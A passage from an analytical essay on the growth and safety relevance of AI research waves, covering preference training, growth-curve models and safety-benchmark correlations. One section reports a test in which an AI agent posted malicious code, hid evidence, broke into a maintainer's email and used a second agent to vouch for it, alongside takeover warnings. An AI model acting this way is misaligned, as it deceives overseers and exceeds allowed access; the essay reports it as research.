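If the model gives the word "lazy" a probability of 2% after the first version and 1% after the second, q is log 2, or 0.69. A score of zero means dialect makes no difference.

They then trained the model on HH-RLHF with DPO, ORPO and RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning. The trait scores changed, but the pattern of traits associated with each dialect stayed much the same. Scores for prompts that named a racial group changed more. With DPO, the average shift in trait scores was 0.18 for the dialect pairs and 0.37 in the opposite direction for named groups. Both shifts were much smaller (0.05 and 0.03) when the model had first gone through supervised fine-tuning. A second base model, longer training and other preference datasets did not change the main result.

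The study used small models and measured word probabilities rather than decisions about real people. HH-RLHF wasn't designed to correct dialect bias, so the result doesn't show that preference data can never do so. Barnhart and colleagues tried training on preference data translated into African American English, which moved the scores towards that dialect but left the underlying pattern in place. They thought longer training of this kind might help but did not demonstrate a solution. A model that has learned to avoid openly racist statements may still treat speakers of the two dialects differently.

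### Safety method or product improvement

Supporters of preference training can point to its wide use. Sharma and colleagues call RLHF the standard way to align language models, and later methods such as Constitutional AI reuse most of its techniques. Without some such training, nothing in particular would lead a model to refuse a request for help with a crime. In a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended the work, arguing that researchers needed a basic way to train models on human judgements before they could study harder problems, such as how to judge work that people can't evaluate unaided.

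Critics reply that the method rewards approval, which companies would pursue anyway because it sells products. For example, people preferred InstructGPT to the much larger GPT-3, a result with obvious commercial value. Common safety tests may also fail to distinguish a safer model from a more capable one. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with models' general ability, so a company could report better safety without having worked on it.

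Both sides can accept the results on harmful requests, but they disagree about whether the same approach will work when a model's actions are hard to judge. In the backflip experiment, a short clip showed everything that mattered, whereas an AI agent that works for hours may deliver a good result while hiding how it got there. The evidence for preference training comes mostly from short answers, where the method has clearly reduced some harms. That evidence gives little support for relying on it to oversee long agent tasks.

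### Christiano's 2026 warning

Christiano now stresses these limits. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with people no longer able to stop them. In an interview that month (*Paul Christiano*; Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

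Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton regard RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. As an example, Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid evidence, broke into the maintainer's email and used a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for the code.

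The warning covers preference rewards and task rewards, but they fail in different ways. A model trained on preferences can earn reward by pleasing or misleading the person who judges it, as the GPT-4o update showed, while a model trained on task rewards can earn it by passing the check in a way nobody intended. The GitHub case looks more like a task-reward failure, since the agent had a definite challenge to complete and treated a person as an obstacle. The case doesn't establish which reward was responsible, because Anthropic trains its models in several ways and the public account doesn't link the behaviour to any of them.

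Still, there is good reason to think the warning applies more strongly to task rewards when agents act on their own. A test of whether the code works doesn't detect lies the agent told along the way, but a person who read the full record would almost certainly object to them. Task rewards therefore leave out much of what people care about, which is the problem with simple scores that Christiano and colleagues set out to solve in 2017. Preferences can fill in some of what is missing, but only if the judges see what the agent did. If they see only the finished work, training may reward agents that conceal their methods well.

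According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for exploited rewards should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

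## Does preference alignment follow the earlier curves?

Researchers often keep publishing on a method after its limits become known. Papers on adversarial defences, for example, multiplied for years after Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that most defences failed. Doubts about preference training are therefore weak evidence of how much research on it will follow. Historians and sociologists of science have proposed several models of how topics grow, but they disagree about whether a topic normally levels off or declines. None of their models can establish from three years of data where preference alignment will stop.

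### Growth curves and stages

The best-known model comes from the historian Derek de Solla Price's 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*. Science had grown exponentially for about three centuries, by an estimated five orders of magnitude according to the foreword to a later edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*. Price argued that growth of this kind must slow down and reach a ceiling. The logistic curve describes such a path:

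N(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

N(t) is the number of papers in year t, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the year N reaches half of K.

The prediction depends on what N counts. If it is the yearly number of papers, the topic ends on a plateau. If it is the total number published so far, the yearly number is approximately

rN × (1 − N/K),

which rises until t₀ and then falls towards zero. The same S-shaped curve can therefore describe a topic that lasts or one that disappears.

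In 1972 the sociologist Diana Crane added an account of the people involved, which *Two Methods in Search of a Substance* (Coser, 1975) summarises. Important discoveries attract newcomers, and a few productive scientists then train students and set priorities, which leads to rapid growth. Later the original ideas run out, membership and publications decline, and those who remain work on narrower problems with more refined methods. New ideas can then restart growth. The long series of DPO variants with similar results looks like Crane's late stage, although it appeared within about a year of DPO.

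Looking back in *How Scientists Communicate*, Crane (1989) called the model "highly speculative" and its original data very limited, but thought later studies had mostly supported it. Later writers disagree on the number of stages. *Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019) describes both four-stage and five-stage schemes.

The evidence on Price's curve is mixed. In *Revisiting De Solla Price*, Teli and Dutta (2020) collected 198 articles on the growth of various subjects, which reported 214 growth patterns. Of these, 35% were exponential, 31% irregular, 15% logistic and 9% linear, and only five patterns showed a decline. They count both the exponential and logistic patterns, about half the total, as fitting Price's theory. But exponential growth supports only the first half of the theory, and only the logistic patterns showed the later levelling off. Some of the exponential subjects may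 have levelled off after the studies ended.

Declines look far more common when researchers measure shares. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, used 1.46 million preprints posted on arXiv up to 2018. They found that a field's share of all preprints typically follows a lopsided hump called a Gumbel curve:

G(t) = (1/β) × e^(−z) × e^(−e^(−z)), where z = (t − α)/β.

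Here α is the time of the peak and β sets the width. The curve fitted 66 of the 72 fields they tested. The yearly number of preprints was doubling every six years, so a field had to grow by about 12% a year to keep its share. Paper counts were probably still rising in many fields on the falling side of the curve, which helps explain why Teli and Dutta found so few declines.

The choice of fields also favoured this result. Singh and colleagues started with 175 fields and kept those with at least ten years of activity, a single peak, and at least three years of data on each side of it. These criteria excluded any field that was still rising, had reached a long plateau with no clear peak, or had a second wave, as adversarial robustness and explainability did. The result describes how fields decline once they have started to, but it doesn't show that every field will decline. Many of the categories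 are also as broad as materials science, so they may be poor guides to a topic as narrow as preference alignment.

### Ideas that spread like infections

Another group of models treats a new idea as a contagious disease. William Goffman and Vaun Newill proposed this in 1964. In their model, as *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) explains, papers carry the infection from one scientist to another. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, developed the approach further and tested it on six fields. They divided a population of N researchers into four groups:

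- S, those who might take up the idea;
- E, those who are learning it but have not yet published on it;
- I, those who publish on it and can pass it on;
- R, those who have moved on.

Without one extra term that most of the fields did not need, the equations are

dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N
dE/dt = βSI/N − κE
dI/dt = κE − γI
dR/dt = γI.

Λ is the rate at which new people arrive, β measures how effectively contact spreads the idea, 1/κ is the average length of an apprenticeship, and 1/γ is the average time a person stays active. The ratio R₀ = β/γ is the number of people one active researcher would win over if everyone else were still available. The number of people learning or using the idea grows only while R₀ × S/N is above 1, where S/N is the share of the population still available. With R₀ = 3, growth stops when that share falls to a third. A steady supply of new students can postpone that point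 for a long time.

Bettencourt and colleagues fitted the model to the total number of authors who had published in each field. For prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease, that number closely followed an S-curve. For cosmic inflation, a theory of the early universe, it rose in almost a straight line for more than 20 years. The model matched both, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the model has up to nine adjustable values for each field.

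The model's forecast for quantum computing implied that growth would begin to level off within five to ten years, but research on the subject expanded rapidly in the late 2010s as companies and governments invested in it. The equations also don't allow researchers to return after moving on, so those who had worked on altered images and later returned to study jailbreaks would not fit the model.

### Why three years of data cannot fix the ceiling

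Such forecasts easily go wrong because logistic curves with very different ceilings look almost the same at the start. Both curves in the table below have r = 1.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 (t₀ = 4) | Ceiling of 4,000 (t₀ = 5.39) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 2 | 119 | 130 |
| 4 | 500 | 798 |
| 6 | 881 | 2,592 |
| 8 | 982 | 3,726 |

The two curves differ by only 11 papers in year 2, about as much as a count of that size would vary by chance. The lower curve is already at half its ceiling by the time they have clearly separated.

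The available figures for preference alignment have the same problem. The rough estimates from Silva and Oduro's safety papers are 29 papers on alignment training in 2023, 106 in 2024 and 234 in 2025. Only one logistic curve passes through these three points, and its ceiling is about 340 papers a year. The ceiling would be about 690 if the true number for 2024 were 90, and 1,700 if it were 85. Below about 82 there would be no ceiling, because growth would be speeding up. A 20% error in one year can therefore change the forecast fivefold, and these estimates could easily be wrong by that much.

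### The four waves by years since their start

Comparing preference alignment with the earlier waves might narrow the range, but the data for those waves start too late. The table shows each wave's approximate share of papers by year, counting from the first year of rapid public interest. That year is 2014 for adversarial robustness, 2016 for fairness and explainability, and 2023 for preference alignment, because ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. The shares come from different sets of conferences, and those for preference alignment are rough estimates.

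| Years since start | Adversarial robustness | Fairness | Explainability | Preference alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 0.3% |
| 1 | – | – | – | 0.7% |
| 2 | – | – | – | 1.2% |
| 3 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | – | 1.8% | – | – |
| 5 | – | 2.4% | – | – |
| 6 | – | 2.5% | – | – |
| 7 | – | 2.5% | about 4% | – |
| 8 | – | 3.5% | about 4% | – |
| 9 | – | 2.9% | – | – |

No row contains both preference alignment and an earlier wave, so we can't compare their speeds directly. Preference alignment produced more papers early on, with more than 200 in its third calendar year, whereas fairness had 57 in its fourth. But conferences were much smaller when fairness was at that stage. A topic with 1.1% of the papers at the five large conferences would have had about 220 papers in 2025 and 40 in 2018. Fairness may well have had 40 papers in 2018, in which case its share rose about as fast as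 preference alignment's.

Only fairness has a long enough series to show a plateau. Its share stopped rising about five years after the start, though the jump in 2024 makes this uncertain. Explainability shows no clear plateau, and no one has published a yearly share for adversarial robustness.

The waves also differ in whether and how they declined. Adversarial robustness probably lost share worldwide while its paper count kept growing, but the count fell in the United States and Germany. Neither fairness nor explainability has clearly declined as a whole, although work on fairness theory lost share at NeurIPS. The clearest sign of a relative decline in preference alignment is that the share of "RLHF" in a feed of popular preprints fell from mid-2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Comparable monthly data don't exist for the first years of the other waves, so those waves may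 have had similar dips.

Diffusion models allow a closer comparison because they are a technical topic from the same period. They are image generators that learn to turn random noise into pictures. Khanbayov and Kurban give the following counts of diffusion model papers at the five conferences they studied.

| Year | Papers on diffusion models | Growth on the year before | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
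| 2022 | 128 | – | 1.5% |
| 2023 | 757 | 5.9-fold | 6.2% |
| 2024 | 1,696 | 2.2-fold | 11.8% |
| 2025 | 2,101 | 1.2-fold | 10.6% |

Their share started to fall three years after the surge began, while the count was still rising. The estimates for preference alignment imply growth of about 3.6-fold in 2024 and 2.2-fold in 2025, so a similar slowdown in 2026 would reduce its share too. The resemblance is only suggestive, because those growth rates come from safety research as a whole.

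### An early-warning rule

Instead of fitting a whole curve, Khanbayov and Kurban looked for signs that a topic was about to surge. Their rule flags a keyword if it meets four conditions:

- it first reached three papers a year within the past three years;
- it grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two yearly intervals;
- it appeared at three or more of the five conferences;
- it had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

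They applied the rule to 223 topics as of 2022 and checked which at least tripled their yearly count at some point in 2023–2025.

| | Tripled | Did not triple |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

Of the topics the rule flagged, 27% tripled (its precision), twice the 13.5% rate among all 223 topics. The rule flagged 63% of the topics that tripled (its recall). The test was slightly easier than a true forecast. Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds with data up to 2021, but they chose the conditions after studying five successful topics, some of which surged after 2021.

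The wrongly flagged topics include federated learning, contrastive learning, causal inference and offline reinforcement learning. Khanbayov and Kurban describe them as having plateaued, but the topics' yearly counts reached 1.6 to 2.5 times the 2022 level, while all papers at the five conferences grew 2.3-fold by 2025. If a topic with 2.5-fold growth peaked in 2025, its share rose slightly. A topic that tripled by 2025 increased its share by only about a third. The rule therefore gives little information about plateaus like the one in fairness research.

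Of these errors, the one about offline reinforcement learning is the most relevant to preference alignment. Offline reinforcement learning trains a system on recorded experience without letting it try new actions, much as DPO trains a model on a fixed set of comparisons. It grew fast and looked promising, but its paper count peaked at only 1.6 times the 2022 level, while the conferences had grown by much more than that by 2025. Muntakim and colleagues also found that sampled papers on a similar topic fell by 35% between 2019–2021 and 2022–2024. As with their fairness topic, this suggests a loss of share rather than a fall in the number of papers.

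The rule could flag preference alignment under one keyword and miss it under another. "DPO" dates from 2023, so it would meet the recency condition. The broader topic of learning from preferences probably had three papers a year before 2022, so it would fail that condition. The rule missed the surge in interpretability for the same reason.

### Eight months up and one month down

Du and colleagues report a much faster life cycle in Paper Espresso, their feed of popular preprints. The median topic took eight months to go from its first appearance to its highest monthly share, then one month to fall to half that share. They conclude that AI topics rise gradually and fade abruptly. If these timings held for research in general, a topic could rise and fade between two editions of a conference.

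Chance could produce much of this pattern, because the analysis includes topics with as few as 15 papers over almost three years. Suppose a topic's popularity stays constant for 15 months, at an average of one paper a month. Its best month has about a 71% chance of having three or more papers. After a month with three, the next month has about a three-in-four chance of having one or none, and the topic would appear to have lost more than half its popularity.

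The eight-month rise has a similar weakness. If a topic's popularity stays level for 17 months, each of those months is about equally likely to be the highest. The median time to the "peak" would then be eight months, even though there was no real peak.

For a topic with 30 papers a month, chance would seldom cut the number in half, so a one-month fall of that size would be better evidence of a real decline. Du and colleagues give a single median for all topics, large and small. The median may also leave out the most durable topics, since a topic that has never dropped to half of its peak has no half-life to measure.

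Singh and colleagues' curve has the opposite shape. The fall from the peak to half its height takes about one and a half times as long as the rise from half to the peak, so a four-year rise would be followed by a fall of about six years. They studied much larger fields and measured yearly shares, so random variation mattered less. Neither result applies directly to preference alignment, but the yearly data are a better guide to how long researchers keep publishing on a topic.

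In 2016 Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and colleagues tried to predict a topic's decline from how researchers write about it. They used software to label the role each topic played, such as method or result, in 2.4 million abstracts from 1991–2010. Topics that served as methods tended to be in early growth, while those that appeared as results tended to be in decline. The same analysis could help with preference alignment, because some abstracts use DPO as a method, for example to build a medical chatbot, while others report results about DPO itself, such as how it compares with its variants. But no one seems to have run the analysis on preference papers, and a pattern from journals of that period may not hold for machine-learning conferences.

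### What is different this time

The earlier waves are named after problems that remain when methods change. Researchers could give up saliency maps and still work on explainability. Preference alignment is partly a problem, how to teach a model what people want, and partly a set of methods for solving it. Methods seem to disappear more easily than problems. *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI* (Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne, 2022) classified themes in 257,000 AI articles by how developed they were and how closely they were connected to other themes. Genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by imitating evolution, were a leading theme from 1995 to 2009 and were declining by 2010–2014. Machine learning also lost its leading position but regained it by 2020–2022.

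Such a comeback may be unusual for narrower topics. According to *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (2020), larger research communities rarely grew exceptionally fast once they were more than three years past their peak.

Commercial use should make preference alignment more durable. Companies still train their main models partly on preferences, so students have a practical reason to learn the methods. Among the topics in Paper Espresso that did not fall quickly, instruction tuning lasted longest, with a half-life of seven months. Du and colleagues attribute its persistence to practical use, and it is closely related to the supervised stage before preference training in RLHF. However, companies can use a method without publishing on it, as they did with adversarial robustness.

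Preference alignment also depends heavily on language models, though this weakness is smaller than it looks. Researchers in the earlier waves could move from image classifiers or risk scores to newer systems, whereas most preference papers assume a model that writes answers. However, DPO needs only the probability that a model assigns to an answer, so it could work with a new design that generates text, and researchers already use preference methods on video models.

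The most important difference from the earlier waves is that preference alignment has a direct substitute in verifiable rewards. In the epidemic model, a substitute makes researchers leave sooner and draws away some who would otherwise have joined. If R₀ is 3 and researchers leave twice as fast, R₀ falls to 1.5, and growth stops while two-thirds of them have yet to join. Switching is also easy, because GRPO works with both verifiable rewards and rewards learned from preferences.

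Some earlier research topics were replaced slowly and others quickly. Physicists once had two rival explanations for the large-scale structure of the universe, cosmic strings and inflation, and about 15% of the authors who worked on either one published on both. When measurements began to favour inflation, fewer new authors took up cosmic strings, but Bettencourt and colleagues still found hundreds of new authors and publications on the topic each year. Neural radiance fields declined much faster after their 2023 peak at CVPR. 3D Gaussian splatting, a newer way of building three-dimensional scenes, appeared there in 2024 and had about 38 papers in 2025, more than radiance fields had in any year.

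Like Gaussian splatting, verifiable rewards are easy for researchers to adopt. But splatting could do nearly everything radiance fields did, while verifiable rewards can't replace preferences on tasks without a clear right answer. They are therefore likely to take over in mathematics and programming, where preferences were a poor fit anyway, and to leave a large part of the original problem unaddressed.

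### Three forecasts and how to tell them apart

The evidence is compatible with three futures. In the first, preference alignment plateaus, as fairness did, and keeps a share of roughly 1% of papers as conferences grow. In the second, it becomes part of general post-training, the work of turning a raw language model into a useful product. Most papers would then use preferences as one step among several rather than as their main subject. In the third, researchers stop using preference judgements for most purposes, and the number of papers falls.

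Keyword counts can't distinguish the second future from the third, because "RLHF" and "DPO" would become rarer in both. Researchers could tell the two futures apart by separately counting papers whose main contribution concerns learning from preferences and papers that use preference judgements anywhere in training, whatever the method is called.

| Forecast | Papers mainly about preferences | Papers that use preferences in training |
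|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Share stays level | Share stays level or rises |
| Absorption | Share falls | Share stays level or rises |
| Absolute decline | Count falls | Count falls |

A plateau has to be judged relative to the size of the conferences. If the ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's data grow by 30% in 2026, alignment training would need to rise from about 234 papers to 304 to keep its share. A count between those numbers would be a relative decline. A fall of fewer than about 40 papers could be chance, so only a larger drop, or several years of smaller ones, would show an absolute decline.

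Absorption currently has the most support. Companies combine preferences with other rewards, the same algorithms work with both, and the vocabulary has already begun to change. A plateau is possible if personalisation and other subjective tasks bring in enough new papers to replace those lost to reasoning. An absolute decline is the least likely of the three over the next few years, because it would require a substitute for human judgement on tasks that no program can check, and comparisons by AI judges would still count as preference alignment.

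The 2026 proceedings will be the first to consist almost entirely of papers written after DeepSeek released R1. Using them for this test would require reading the full papers, because abstracts often leave out how the models were trained. It would also require deciding in advance how to classify rubrics, because that choice could move enough papers between the two categories to change the answer.

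## What happens to a wave's safety relevance as it matures

Safety relevance, meaning how far a body of research helps prevent serious harm from AI systems, has to be judged separately from growth in the number of papers. Even a perfect forecast of preference-alignment publications would not show whether the research will still make AI systems safer. Papers on adversarial defences multiplied while most of the defences failed. Fairness research influenced laws even though its share of papers grew little. As the four waves matured, their safety relevance tended to weaken in most papers but survive in a successor field or in a few studies of real systems.

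### Four tests of safety relevance

Four questions help to judge a wave:

- Do researchers state that they want to prevent some harm?
- Do their benchmarks measure safety separately from general capability? If every stronger model gets a better score, the score can't show what safety research achieved.
- Do developers, courts or regulators use the results?
- Does the work lead to later safety research?

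The answers below are judgements based on the evidence for each wave.

| Wave | Stated safety aim | Benchmarks separate from capability | Use in systems or law | Later safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Often abstract at first, clearer since ChatGPT | Yes for active attacks, no for fixed test sets | Little evidence before chatbots | Strong: jailbreaks, prompt injection, red-teaming |
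| Fairness | Clear aim of reducing harm, but disputed as safety | Mixed | Strong in law, uncertain in practice | Limited |
| Explainability | Clear in 2016, not measured since | No accepted benchmark | Widely used, with little proof that it helps people | Strong: mechanistic interpretability |
| Preference alignment | Clear in 2017, missing from many papers on new training methods | No for tests of general quality, yes for refusals | Strong: standard in commercial chatbots | Some: Constitutional AI, scalable oversight |

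No wave clearly passes all four tests, and passing one is little indication of passing the others. Few people used robustness researchers' methods for most of a decade, but the methods were ready when people began to attack chatbots. Fairness researchers influenced courts and city governments but had less effect on what safety researchers study.

Developers also use the methods more readily than the benchmarks. Stanford HAI looked for published results from seven leading models on nine responsible-AI benchmarks. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of them, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks.

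### How closely safety scores follow capability

The question about benchmarks is the easiest to test with numbers. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) does this by comparing models' rankings on safety benchmarks with their rankings on general ability. In the paper, "safetywashing" means presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety.

Each model's capability score is a weighted sum of its results on 12 capability tests, including exam questions and grade-school mathematics, all put on a common scale. The weights come from principal component analysis, a standard technique, which finds the weighted sum that varies most between models. For 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests.

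Ren and colleagues then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark arranged so that a higher score meant a safer model. If no models tie, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the five most capable models, in order, rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and a negative value means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

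For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low.

| Wave | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | ImageNet-A, natural photographs that are hard to classify | 0.98 |
| | ANLI, sentence pairs chosen to fool earlier models | 0.82 |
| | Small pixel changes found by an attack program | −0.42 |
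| | Three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Fairness | BBQ, questions with a clear answer | 0.77 |
| | Discrim-Eval, decisions such as loans and scholarships | 0.33 |
| | CrowS-Pairs, stereotypes in pairs of sentences | 0.29 |
| | BBQ, questions without enough information to answer | −0.37 |
| Preference alignment | TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| | MT-Bench, quality of conversation | 0.79 |
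| | Chatbot Arena, users' votes between two answers | 0.62 |
| | Sycophancy | −0.67 |

Each of these three waves has benchmarks of both kinds. Ren and colleagues left out explainability because it had no well-established benchmarks. They judged that around half of all the safety benchmarks they examined largely measured capability.

The robustness results show how a benchmark can become less relevant to safety as models improve. ANLI and ImageNet-A consist of examples that defeated the models of their day, and Ren and colleagues think these tests may once have measured something distinct from capability. Later models handled the same examples better because they were more capable. An attack program searches for new weaknesses in each model, so scores against it have not risen with capability in the same way. AdvGLUE adds typos and reworded sentences to an ordinary language test, but this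 barely changed the correlation with capability, which was 0.66, compared with 0.62 for the unaltered tasks.

In preference alignment, the benchmarks that researchers most often use for new variants of DPO don't distinguish safety progress from gains in general capability. A developer could raise a model's MT-Bench score by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. By contrast, more capable chat models did worse on sycophancy.

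### Objections to the comparison

A correlation across different models doesn't show that a safety method failed. OpenAI compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, the model it was built from, so a larger base model can't explain the gain on TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant would solve the problem, but they doubt that researchers and companies will do so consistently. Google DeepMind, for example, reported results on the BBQ questions with clear answers as a safety measure, although BBQ includes those questions only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones.

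Another objection is that capability may make models safer in some respects. For example, a model that knows more repeats fewer misconceptions. Ren and colleagues agree, but argue that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that larger models won't solve. This is good advice for allocating research, though it gives little weight to people who use today's models.

A low correlation with capability is even weaker evidence than a high one. A benchmark with random scores would have a correlation near zero, and a weak model may resist a jailbreak only because it can't follow the instructions. Ren and colleagues warn that their method can identify a test that mostly measures capability but can't show that a test is good.

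Sometimes a different score fixes the problem. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always says 60%. Their Brier scores, an average squared error for which lower is better, are 0.09 and 0.24 because the Brier score also improves with accuracy. In language models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a score that measures calibration alone.

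### Later checks on these results

No later study repeats the comparison exactly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) come closest in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. They reasoned that if two benchmarks both measure bias, models should rank similarly on them, and less similarly on a bias benchmark and a reasoning benchmark.

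Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour failed this check because their rankings correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. Refusal tests did better. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, the trade-off that over-refusal tests are designed to reveal. The main patterns were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

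The bias results only partly agree with those of Ren and colleagues. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ follows reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests. One BBQ question mentions a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can miss this through prejudice or careless reading. This matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model.

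A benchmark's scoring method also had a large effect. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks' shared use of a language model as judge predicted similar rankings much better than a shared subject did. Results on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 may therefore agree partly because both use such judges.

Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between safety tests doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad. Safety may have several unrelated parts, and their method doesn't remove the effect of general ability before comparing benchmarks.

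Correlations from small samples can also be unreliable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. The correlation between scores on two of the benchmarks was −0.64 across the first seven models, but 0.02 across 18. A quarter of random groups of seven models would have produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Ren and colleagues had more models, but many came from the same few developers, so a moderate correlation in their table could also change with a different selection of models.

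The choice of score also mattered. R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks, tests whether a model can find unsafe actions in records of what agents did. Its correlation with general knowledge was 0.71 for a score that covers both safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for the proportion of safe records that the model recognised. R-Judge's main published score, F1, has a worse flaw, because a program can score well by always answering "unsafe". If a proportion p of the records is unsafe, such a program scores 2p/(1 + p). With p at 52.7%, this is 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested scored.

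Some newer tests do seem to measure something other than capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour in agent tasks, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and the models' Chatbot Arena ratings. It uses those ratings, which come from users' votes, as a measure of general capability, although Ren and colleagues had tested the same ranking as an alignment benchmark.

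A benchmark can separate safety from capability and still not be useful. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks it reviewed score safety as the proportion of tests a model passes, regardless of how serious the failures are. A model that is occasionally rude could get the same score as one that occasionally helps a poisoner. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that 24 of 40 agent benchmarks measure only safety, so an agent could do well on them by accomplishing nothing. It also notes early reports that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave on their own.

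### What safety papers are about

As safety research has grown, its content has changed. In Silva and Oduro's count of papers at ten conferences, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time in 2025. Labelling errors could explain the small overall lead, but they are unlikely to explain the lead at the seven machine-learning and language conferences, which had 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers.

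The counts below are approximate, because they come from multiplying Silva and Oduro's percentages by the number of safety papers in each year.

| Subject | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 (55.9%) | 417 (32.5%) |
| Attacking, defending, constraining and testing models | 6 (18%) | 769 (60%) |
| Agent foundations | 6 (17.6%) | 8 (0.6%) |
| Other | 3 (9%) | 88 (7%) |

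Agent foundations is theoretical work on how goal-directed systems reason and act. Its share of safety papers fell almost to zero, although the number of papers barely changed. Interpretability also lost share, even though its count grew about 22-fold. There were only 34 safety papers in 2020, so two or three more on any subject would have changed the starting percentages noticeably.

Most safety research at these conferences deals with problems that three of the four waves made popular. Over the six years, interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming (422), alignment training (398) and adversarial robustness (127) made up 78% of the safety papers. Not every interpretability paper descends from explainability research, however, and red-teaming has other roots too.

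Few papers deal with the dangers that AI companies' safety policies emphasise. Silva and Oduro found 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on tests of dangerous capabilities, two on controlling AI systems that may resist oversight, and one on biological risk. These 28 papers are 1.3% of the total.

The figure understates the amount of such work. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where much of this work appears. They also excluded the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, a natural place for tests of dangerous capabilities. Each paper was counted under only one main subject, so a jailbreak study about biological weapons could count as red-teaming. Even so, the true number would have to be about 19 times higher to match adversarial robustness and alignment training combined, and about 27 times higher to match interpretability.

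Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, and that share hardly changed as the field grew. It ranges from 2% for interpretability to 46% for auditing, with red-teaming at 22%. An abstract that mentions only catastrophic risk doesn't count here, so a low share doesn't mean the researchers had no safety aim.

Silva and Oduro object to where the field draws its boundaries. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, or alignment training itself, can harm speakers of African American English. The papers presented these findings as ethics, even though they concern side effects of safety methods. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts mentions Black communities.

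Under the broader definition of safety in *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), the waves drifted less, because making a system reliable is already a safety aim. The review covers 383 papers that stated a clear need for safe AI as part of their motivation. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. The review's examples of influential safety work include the tests that exposed faulty saliency maps, a study of adversarial robustness, and the training of language models with human feedback. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see such work as a continuation of ordinary safety engineering and worry that a focus on human extinction drives away the researchers who do it. Their search ended in November 2023, before most of the recent growth.

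ETO also uses a broad definition. Its figures imply about 56,000 safety articles worldwide in 2019–2024, roughly 26 times as many as Silva and Oduro found at ten conferences over a similar period. The United States has the most (11,829), followed by China (6,772). Growth was 66% in the United States, 139% in Germany, 365% in China and 1,481% in India, which started from a very low level.

These figures help explain why American and German output on adversarial machine learning fell over the same years. Safety research was growing in both countries, so researchers had probably moved to other safety topics or adopted newer terms rather than lost interest in safety.

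Comparisons between ETO's releases are less reliable. An earlier one put the American share at 30% of about 45,000 articles in 2018–2023, or some 13,500 articles. The newer total for 2019–2024 is lower, although American output was growing, so ETO must have changed its data or how it classifies articles. The earlier release also found that safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, so other researchers do read this work.

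### Separate groups of researchers

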